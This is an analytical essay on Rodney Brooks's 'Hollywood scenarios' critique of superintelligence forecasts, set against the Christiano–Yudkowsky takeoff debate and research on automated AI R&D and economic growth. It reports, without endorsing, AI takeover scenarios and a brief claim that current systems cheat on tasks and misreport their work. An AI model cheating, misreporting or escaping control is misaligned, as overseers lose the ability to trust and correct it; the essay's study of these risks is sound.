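# Rodney Brooks's "Hollywood scenarios": the error of imagining superintelligence in an unchanged world

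## Brooks's argument and the predictions it was aimed at

In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the name "Hollywood scenarios" to the forecasting mistake of adding one new technology to a world otherwise like today's. He was thinking of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Brooks thought that many people who fear such a system imagine it arriving suddenly in the present, as aliens do in films. He replied that weaker machines will come first, and that by the time superintelligence exists, the world will have changed and people will have learned from living with those machines.

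Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and later directed its artificial intelligence laboratory. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and for years also made military robots.

### Two versions of one essay

Brooks published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* as a blog post on 7 September 2017. *MIT Technology Review* published a shorter version on 6 October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. In *AI: great expectations* (2025), Brooks called the magazine version "a more tightly edited form" of the post.

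The blog post and the magazine version differ in how they describe the people Brooks is criticising. On the blog they are pessimists "who indulge in predictions C and D", where C stands for machines with misaligned values and D for machines that hate us. The magazine wording, quoted in a 2018 forum thread, *Artificial intelligence*, is "predictions about AI getting out of control and killing people". The magazine's introduction also combines C and D. In the passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), Brooks writes of AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us". The blog post is the better guide to his targets, because someone who read only the magazine could easily conclude that he was criticising only predictions of murderous robots.

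### The four predictions

The mildest prediction on Brooks's list is that researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Brooks accepts that AGI is possible in principle, and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he put it "far, far further away" than other pundits did, and said humans might not be clever enough to build it at all.

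Another prediction is the Singularity, the idea that AI will become better than humans at AI research and keep improving itself until nobody can foresee the result. IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report *The Singularity* described it as smarter machines producing still smarter ones "in weeks or days rather than decades or years". Brooks answered in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That answer is now out of date, since by 2025 Brooks himself counted writing programs among the more consistently successful uses of language models.

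Brooks's category of "misaligned values" covers machines that are superhuman at getting things done but do not share human values. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which ends up converting all the matter it can reach into them. Brooks thinks no such program could exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. He adds that people lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, without proving any theorems about them.

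The last group of predictions, which Brooks calls "even wronger", has machines actively disliking humans and setting out to destroy them. He traces this idea through films: *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where the damage is confined to one spaceship; *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), where it covers the planet; and *I, Robot* (2004). He leaves out military robots as a separate subject.

AI-risk writers, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, care about the distinction between misaligned and hostile machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation devoted to that danger, drew it in 2015 in a reply to an earlier Brooks essay. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* complained that Brooks seemed to attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom a "Hollywood-style robot apocalypse", in which machines acquire pride and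 resentment and then rebel. In MIRI's account, Bostrom's scenario requires no emotions, only a planner good enough that its plans treat people as resources or competition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had likewise located the danger in skilled pursuit of a badly specified goal. Each side has therefore accused the other of thinking in films, but MIRI was talking about the machine's motives and Brooks about the world around the machine.

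### The Hollywood error among the seven

Brooks lists seven ways of thinking that lead to bad predictions, and says of each where he thinks it does the most damage. He charges the sixth, Hollywood scenarios, to misaligned values and hostile machines. The other six are these:

| Error | What goes wrong | Predictions it damages most |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run | All four |
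| Imagining magic | People set no limits on a technology too remote to understand | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines |
| Performance versus competence | People see a machine do one task and credit it with the wider ability a human would have | AGI, Singularity, misaligned values |
| Suitcase words | Words such as "learn" cover many abilities, and people assume that the machine has them all | AGI, Singularity |
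| Exponentials | People extend a curve of fast growth past the point where it stops | AGI and, above all, the Singularity |
| Speed of deployment | People underestimate how long new machines take to spread | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines |

The Hollywood error is easily confused with two others that Brooks describes, imagining magic and exponentials. Imagining magic is a mistake about the machine itself. Brooks suggests that Isaac Newton, having seen an iPhone glow, play music and do sums, might suppose that it could also run forever without charging or turn lead into gold. The exponentials error is a mistake about the pace of progress. Brooks's example is the storage on a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. On that curve the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year held 256, because customers had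 stopped needing more room for their music. The Hollywood error is a mistake about the world around the machine. A forecaster could be realistic about what a machine can do, and allow two centuries for its invention, but still make this error by imagining it in a present-day kitchen.

Oddly, Brooks does not say that people who predict the Singularity make the Hollywood error, although their prediction comes with the main reason to expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly, which is that AI could improve itself. He answers that argument earlier in the essay, where he introduces the Singularity, and does not mention it in the Hollywood passage.

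### Newspapers, pay phones and time travel

Brooks grants that a plot with one abrupt change can make sense. Aliens come from somewhere else, and the killer robot in the *Terminator* films travels back from the future, so nothing in the society they disrupt has to lead up to their arrival. An invention is different because people have to develop it, and they will be developing other things in the meantime.

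His first example of the error is *Bicentennial Man*, in which a walking, talking household robot serves breakfast to a man who then picks up a printed newspaper. Brooks asks why the man has no tablet, podcast or direct neural link to the internet. The example is a little unfair. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Bicentennial Man*, the robot joins the household in 2005, when plenty of people still read the news on paper, though no such robot existed. I think Brooks's complaint holds only for the combination of robot and newspaper, because a society able to build that robot by 2005 would have had to be well ahead of the real one in much else.

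Brooks took his second example, *Blade Runner*, from the economist and journalist Tim Harford. The 1982 film is set in Los Angeles in November 2019. Marketplace's *What "Blade Runner" got right — and wrong — about our 2019 tech* (2019) noted that the city has flying cars and artificial humans almost indistinguishable from real ones. When the detective Rick Deckard wants to reach one of these artificial humans, Rachael, he calls her from a pay phone. Brooks describes it as a plain coin telephone, but Harford's *What we get wrong about technology* (2017) had described a "graffiti-scrawled videophone", so the filmmakers had updated the telephone somewhat.

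Harford's essay supports the point better than the films can. He argues that new inventions "do not appear in isolation" and that they reshape the societies that adopt them. Gutenberg's printing press depended on cheap paper, because a single Bible on parchment took the skins of 250 sheep, too many to supply a long print run. Films show only how screenwriters imagine the future, and screenwriters have good reason to keep most of the setting familiar. Brooks moves directly from the films to the claim that many AI researchers and pundits are "similarly imagination challenged". He names none of them in the passage and quotes no forecast that leaves the rest of the world unchanged.

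### The grumpy machines

Brooks predicts a gradual progression instead of a shock. Long before any evil superintelligence, he writes, there will be somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines. Before those there will be "really grumpy" machines, preceded by "quite annoying" ones and, earlier still, "arrogant unpleasant" ones. He expects people to adjust the machines and their surroundings as they go.

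Brooks had been making this argument for fifteen years. In an interview for Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he said that engineers would build robots one after another, keeping the traits people liked, and that "we'll put controls in them" if they became uppity. He thought a lone genius was no more likely to build a monster than somebody was to build a 747 in the backyard. In his TED talk *Robots will invade our lives* (2003), he said that a "mildly bad" robot would come before any "super bad" one, and a "not so bad" robot before that, and that "we're just not going to let it go that way." The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this sequence in a 2018 book and reprinted the passage in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023).

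Brooks's joke works well for hostile machines but less well for misaligned ones, because a system that pursues the wrong goal need not go through a grumpy stage first. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives a mild example of misalignment. After buying an airline ticket, he sees advertisements for flights to the same city on every page. He blames a poorly designed evaluation function, the part of a program that scores how well it is doing. He does not connect the example to his sequence, but it would be a natural first step in a sequence about misaligned goals.

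Brooks does not rule out challenges, but he argues that they will not be "as suddenly unexpected as many people think". This is a narrower claim than saying that superintelligence will be safe, because people can see a danger coming for years and still handle it badly.

### The argument in steps

Brooks writes all this in a few loose paragraphs. Set out in order, the argument has three premises:

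1. Weaker machines will come before superintelligence.
2. By the time superintelligence exists, those machines and other technologies will have changed the world.
3. Experience with the weaker machines will let people adapt.

From these Brooks concludes that superintelligence will not come as a shock, and that scenarios which assume a shock mislead.

On a minimal reading, the first premise is trivial, since chess computers and Roombas already exist. To support the conclusion, some of the weaker machines must be close enough to superintelligence to show what it would be like, and must be around long enough to matter. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Brooks's own essay, where he calls the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that nobody saw coming. The second premise is in tension with his argument, under the seventh error, that new machines take decades to spread. The third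 depends most on people, who must draw the right lessons from weaker machines and then act on them.

Researchers now usually discuss the first two premises in terms of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff is so abrupt that superintelligence arrives before weaker systems have transformed the world. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems transform the world first, though the transition may still take only a few years. Brooks forecasts a slow takeoff, but he does not use these terms in the essay.

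MIRI pointed out in its reply that the speed of takeoff is a separate matter from the date of AGI. Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after the first AGI, because AI systems would take over the work of improving AI. He was much less sure that AGI was near, and thought 10% was too low a probability that it would still not exist in 2075, or even 2100. Someone with those views can accept that the world will look very different when AGI arrives. They disagree with Brooks about what happens after that, and whether anyone will have time to adjust.

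### A criticism and a forecast

In this passage, Brooks both criticises how people imagine the future and forecasts what it will be like. His criticism is that a forecaster who changes one thing and holds the rest fixed has skipped most of the work of forecasting. That criticism can be sound even if his forecast fails. If some laboratory went from modest systems to superintelligence within a few months, the world would look much as it had before, and the forecaster who held it fixed would be right by luck. Another forecaster might think hard about intermediate machines and conclude that they will arrive too close together to help.

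Brooks goes further than his criticism supports when he says that imagined shocks "will never be right, or even close". A few paragraphs earlier, he approvingly quotes Harford's remark that forecasting technology is "an entertaining but fruitless game".

A reader challenged this in the comments on Brooks's post, writing that the same style of argument could dismiss global warming, since no human society had ever lived through a rapid change of the global climate. The reader also pointed out that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades. Brooks replied that there were data for global warming, whereas "there is no evidence at all that super intelligence machines are possible". This is a reasonable argument against being frozen by fear of every imaginable disaster, but it doesn't support the forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually, because in 2017 Brooks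 had no data on how it would arrive either. That forecast depends on how AI systems improve, and in particular on how much each one improves on the last.

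## Will weaker machines come before superintelligence?

Brooks supports his first premise with little more than the remark that superintelligent machines "will evolve technologically over time". Five months later, in February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a fuller argument for the same premise. Christiano does not name Brooks and, unlike him, takes the danger from AI seriously.

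### A slightly worse machine

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse superintelligence, he adds, would still be extremely powerful and would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much as the full version. So people will have to deal with very powerful AI before anything stronger.

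The economics of training AI make it more plausible that weaker machines will come first. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have justified spending half as much on one that would transform the world but couldn't take it over.

The claim about effects matters most because it rules out precursors as harmless as the Roomba. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) lists chess engines, computers and ships among the inventions that improved gradually and so support Christiano's view. Christiano himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and according to the same summary he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

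### Reactors and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021. He granted that a precursor nearly always exists, and that anyone looking back can find one, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

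His clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When an atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The chain reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. An hour before the Chicago reactor reached 1, it was almost as good but produced hardly any power.

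Yudkowsky compared nuclear chain reactions with multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by about 0.2 percent. After 10,000 rounds of fission, a reaction at 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one at 1.001 has grown to about 22,000 times its original size. He thought AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

The weaker reactor did come first, as Christiano's argument predicts, but only by an hour. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had shown the order of events and then assumed that "before" meant five years rather than five days. Brooks's sequence of annoying, grumpy and belligerent machines has the same weakness, because he never says how long each stage would last.

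Yudkowsky's other main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no great consequences, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. If AI developed this way, several increases in scale might bring modest improvements, and then another of the same size might bring superintelligence.

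Christiano had anticipated this example in 2018. He wrote that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful machines and will take such improvements as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales jump overnight when it opens one, but few firms that care about profit would make that mistake.

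Yudkowsky was not persuaded. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans, and with little further change they could design nuclear power stations. To him this proves that a small change in design can produce very general intelligence, whatever the process behind the change was optimizing for.

Christiano's argument is the stronger one for abilities that developers can measure and sell. It is weaker for abilities that appear only once several others are in place, since developers cannot optimise for something they do not yet know how to test. The change from chimpanzees to humans is also less sudden than it sounds, because about seven million years of intermediate species separate the two. Astral Codex Ten scales those seven million years to the history of AI since 1955 and gets about one year, though it calls the comparison forced.

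### Brooks's isolated breakthroughs

Yudkowsky could have found some support in Brooks's essay. Under the fifth error, exponentials, Brooks warns readers not to expect AI to improve along a smooth curve. He says deep learning took thirty years to develop, and other neglected lines of research may bring "a rapid step increase in performance of many AI applications". He knows of no law governing how often this will happen. But under the sixth error, he writes that "we will not suddenly be surprised" by superintelligence.

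These statements are compatible if each breakthrough covers only a small part of the distance to superintelligence. In 2017 Brooks thought the distance was enormous, so he could reasonably expect many breakthroughs with plenty of time between them. But he set no limit on the size of a breakthrough, and a breakthrough of the same size matters more when machines are already close to human level. The steadier progress Christiano expects would remove the difficulty, but his view relies on the kind of extrapolation Brooks tells people to distrust.

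### AI that does AI research

The interval between weak and strong systems could also shrink without a great breakthrough if AI takes over the work of improving AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also from Astral Codex Ten, explains that early systems speed up research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last stages take much less time than the first.

Steady growth can look abrupt. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and this ratio grows tenfold each year. After one year, total research has risen by about 9%. After two years it has about doubled, and after three it is about eleven times its starting level.

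Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. They calculate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

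All this extra labour would achieve less if the remaining problems became harder just as quickly. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research and r is exactly 1, the growth in research labour offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a constant pace. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI to estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data are thin, and Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start such an acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close.

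Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold closely resembling the reactor's. He defines a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and development, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the growing difficulty of research corresponds to the neutrons a reactor loses. Astral Codex Ten had objected to Yudkowsky's comparison on the grounds that AI has no counterpart to those neutrons.

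However, the model does not produce a visible jump at the threshold. Just above it, improvements reinforce one another so weakly that the process may look like ordinary acceleration. The reactor comparison is therefore less alarming in one respect, since the first days above the threshold need not be dramatic. But this does little to help Brooks's argument, because people could pass the threshold without noticing.

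### What could slow the process

Each generation of AI takes time to develop, and Burtsev shows that this limits the speed of the feedback. If τ is the delay before an improvement returns as better research, the growth rate of its effects cannot exceed (ln R)/τ, however much effort researchers add. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, for example, the effects can at most double every six months. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

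Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, research labour can readily substitute for computing power, so a shortage of chips need not stop AI from accelerating its own development. That no longer holds if researchers can learn what works only from experiments on the scale of the largest models, because millions of artificial researchers would then spend much of their time waiting for chips. Nobody has settled which description is right, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

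Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the related point that waiting for test results limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery. He simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents are better at choosing which to test. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. Luuk assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, which is reasonable for a chemical reaction but more doubtful for a computer program. He accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes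 much AI research.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Adding those researchers took decades of hiring and training. They calculate that a little over a year of growth in computing power and efficiency would supply the same increase in artificial researchers at the same cost. They are less confident that developers could devise tests fast enough to tell whether a superhuman system has really improved, and without such tests self-improvement might fizzle out.

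Most of these obstacles count much more against a takeoff lasting days than against one lasting a year or two. A shortage of computing power could be a more serious obstacle, because it might prevent the feedback from building up at all.

### How fast machines have been improving

The resources behind AI have grown fairly smoothly. Genewein and colleagues combine chip improvements, spending on chips and algorithmic efficiency into one measure, effective compute, which they conservatively estimate grows about tenfold a year. They attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This record supports Christiano's view, and it supports Brooks's conclusion better than his own picture of progress as isolated events does.

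Particular abilities can arrive more abruptly. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a test of difficult science questions. By 2025, the best models outscored people who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant fields. Weaker models did come first, but only about two years passed between near-random scores and scores above the experts'.

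In the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, the writer Gwern argued that a model's score at predicting text does not show when it will be able to do something important. If the score improved by one point a year, a system might be useless after twenty years and strong enough to take over the world after twenty-one. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual progress on measures closer to real use, such as what people pay for AI's work, and that anyone who disagreed with these measures should propose others.

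It is less clear whether AI progress has sped up overall. Chan and colleagues call the progress of the last few years rapid but largely steady, while Genewein and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report, say that gains on many tests are accelerating. Even a clear acceleration would not prove that AI was driving it, because, as Burtsev points out, more hardware or human effort can have the same effect.

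Programming allows the most direct comparison with 2017, when Brooks judged that no program understood a page of code as well as a student in their first month. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks only if they took experts seconds, while the best systems now complete some that take experts hours to days. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks.

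In 2021 Christiano predicted that a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, would greatly speed up programming before anything more drastic happened. So far he has been right. People have had several years to get used to machines that program, but the later stages have passed quickly. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Current systems still cheat on some tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028.

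## Will the world have changed by the time superintelligence arrives?

Some of the weaker machines Brooks predicted now exist, and at Anthropic they write most of the code. His second premise is that such machines and other new technologies will have changed the world before superintelligence arrives.

In 2018 Christiano made nearly the same complaint as Brooks, but about fellow AI-risk writers. He pictured AGI approaching in a world where "everything is already going crazy". Others, he wrote, were planning for "a world that looks kind of like 2018", except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. Brooks had not named anyone who made this mistake. Some of the people Christiano had in mind replied, giving reasons for expecting the world to stay much the same.

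### Doubling in four years

Under Christiano's proposed economic test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, since 1.19⁴ ≈ 2. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.03, or about 23 years. The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the condition, because the economy would also have doubled over a four-year window containing that year. If growth stayed at 3% until the one-year doubling began, output would rise by less than 13% in the preceding four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

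A fast takeoff would be very unusual. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled over some period before it had ever doubled over a period four times as long. The only clear case fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. There was probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though records that old are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not meet this criterion.

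But a slow takeoff need not give much warning. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an economy in which AI can replace people at everything and its output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the numbers work out like this:

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises from 1% to 4% | 2% |
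| 2 | rises from 4% to 11% | 7% |
| 3 | rises from 11% to 33% | 20% |
| 4 | rises from 33% to 100% | 50% |
| 5 | rises from 100% to 300% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff is slow. Yet AI adds only about 2% to output in the first year, which would be easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs. People would have perhaps three years of obvious change before the economy doubled in a single year.

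### Yudkowsky's ordinary economy

Yudkowsky expects the world to fail Christiano's test. In their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he forecast that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until the end, when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He had an argument for this forecast, though it sounds like the kind of plot Brooks was mocking.

He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Flawless machine translation would not let workers move freely between countries, because language is only one of the barriers. Laws that stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. He imagined that the company whose AI ended the world could have used the same technology for a true self-driving car, but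 that regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended. Only an AI powerful enough to get around governments would escape these limits, and by then nobody could control it.

Christiano replied that better AI could help make solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse them. He also expected adoption to speed up gradually, because today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, and systems of intermediate power should fall somewhere between. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in one year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture without some political upheaval, such as AI-driven persuasion that got governments to allow more housing, but he did not rule it out.

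Yudkowsky's argument is more persuasive about weak AI than about strong AI. Many useful inventions have waited years for permission or customers, but that does not show that a stronger system could escape the same obstacles in seconds. He bases that claim on his view that AI will cross a threshold like a nuclear reactor's.

He also expected daily life to change. Asked what the world might look like in ten years if AGI had not yet arrived, he suggested self-driving cars, a much better coding assistant, and AI companions that had become a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of moral panic. But he expected the growth rate to stay the same.

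### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI Impacts study, thinks the thing to watch is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, rather than economic output. The abilities that let a machine overpower its opponents may differ from those that make an economy grow, and the two may take different lengths of time to have an effect.

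His example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850.

Kokotajlo also describes two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In one, companies earn a lot from weaker AI and everybody is alarmed about what is coming, but robots and self-driving cars take years to spread. Growth then leaps from 3% to 300%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had plenty of notice. In the other, a government takes over the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon gains control, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so growth rises gradually and the takeoff counts as slow.

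This helps Brooks's case, because he never claimed that growth would speed up. His premise could be true in a world with ordinary growth, if weaker machines had changed how people worked, fought or governed. But the premise guarantees little. In the conquest example, the world had changed enormously by 1700 for the peoples Europeans had conquered, and that did not leave them better able to resist.

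### Old machines in new factories

Brooks himself supplies some of the best evidence for an unchanged world. In discussing the seventh error on his list, speed of deployment, he argues that old equipment stays in use for decades because it still works and replacing it costs money. In 2017 the US Air Force was flying B-52 bombers built no later than 1963 and planned to keep them until at least 2040. Brooks regularly saw decades-old equipment in factories, including PCs running a version of Windows from 1990. Even new factories used programmable logic controllers, which manufacturers introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, and engineers still programmed the controllers as though they were networks of relays.

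Tesla was then hiring technicians for these controllers, to automate production of what Brooks considered the car with the most advanced AI software. Like the pay phone in *Blade Runner*, the controllers were an old technology still in use beside a much newer one. If Brooks is right about deployment, films that show a robot and a newspaper at the same breakfast table may be more realistic than he allows.

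The sixth and seventh errors Brooks describes are compatible if superintelligence is far enough away. Even slow technologies can spread in a century, and in 2017 Brooks expected a very long wait. The two are harder to reconcile if the capabilities of the best systems get well ahead of deployment.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is imprecise, because changing how a question is framed can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Still, the researchers evidently thought machines would be able to do people's jobs long before they actually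 did them. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. On those dates, superintelligence could arrive while most people still drive their own cars to work.

### A superintelligence would have to wait too

Brooks could reasonably reply that whatever slows the spread of weaker machines should also slow a superintelligence that tries to act in the physical world. He comes close to saying this when he dismisses the paper-clip machine by arguing that factories will need people to deal with their "physical wiring" for decades. To reconfigure a factory, consultants study it for weeks, and then teams of tradespeople rewire it. A superintelligence might design a better factory in an afternoon, but it would still need tradespeople to do the rewiring.

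This argument works well against a plan that requires thousands of factories, but less well against harm done through existing computers and networks, because software can spread to them at almost no cost. A clever machine could also do the consultants' part of the job much faster. Yudkowsky would add that a dangerous AI has no reason to apply for permits, and that it might build microscopic machines without using existing industry at all. Brooks would probably call that imagining magic, and nobody has shown that such machines could be built quickly.

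This reply does not rescue the second premise. On this view, superintelligence might still arrive in a world much like today's, and the hope is that such a world would be hard to take over quickly.

### Brooks's record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had "held up pretty well", although he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit that prediction, but he admits he had no idea it would be them.

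In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged the outcomes of seven more predictions in July, before their dates had arrived. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. People still intervened remotely when its cars needed help. No robot could reliably help an elderly person in and out of bed.

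Most of these predictions say "no earlier than" a given date, so Brooks is right if progress is slow. They still deserve some credit, since companies were promising much faster progress. But they are mainly about machines in the physical world, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI's abilities will grow.

Brooks's judgement of software looks less secure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that "we are not on the verge of the elimination of coding as a job", or of replacing scientists with AI. In the January scorecard, Brooks acknowledged real progress in coding assistants but called programming a "high impact, but narrow use field". Programming is particularly important to the speed of takeoff, however, because much AI research consists of writing and testing programs.

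Brooks restated his view of deployment in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He says software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping the world's economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. He describes language models as sixty years in the making and does not mention superintelligence. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten these periods to about ten years, Brooks accused the reader of the "this time is different mistake". He offered past technologies as evidence, but no argument about AI in particular.

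Brooks's figures create a problem for his premise that the world will have changed by the time superintelligence arrives. If language models began to spread in 2023, when Brooks says people generally accepted them as the next big thing, they would not be in use at full scale until about 2043 and would not have reshaped the economy until after 2073. A superintelligence built in the 2030s would arrive before either date. To argue consistently that both the sixth and seventh errors are errors, Brooks has to maintain that superintelligence is many decades away. Building annoying and grumpy machines first would not be enough to change the world, because those machines would also need time to spread.

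### The economy and everyday life in 2026

World growth has so far stayed ordinary, as Yudkowsky expected. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that in October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027. It forecast 2.3% growth in the United States in both 2026 and 2027. Higher oil prices are slowing the world economy, and the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage.

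These rates leave little time for a slow takeoff if superintelligence comes soon. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2031. A slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to begin by January 2027. If the IMF's growth forecast for 2027 is right, output would have to grow by about 25% a year for the following three years.

Investment in AI has changed much more than overall growth. According to Fortune (2025), the economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025, but 92% of its growth. Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that the boom added less to US growth than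 to spending, because much of the hardware was imported.

Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody yet does anything useful with it. An article published by the IMF (2026) argues that the statistics overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting this investment, but understate its wider effects by missing productivity gains. The statistics also missed early productivity gains from computers. Ordinary growth is therefore not proof that AI has changed little, but it is evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed the economy.

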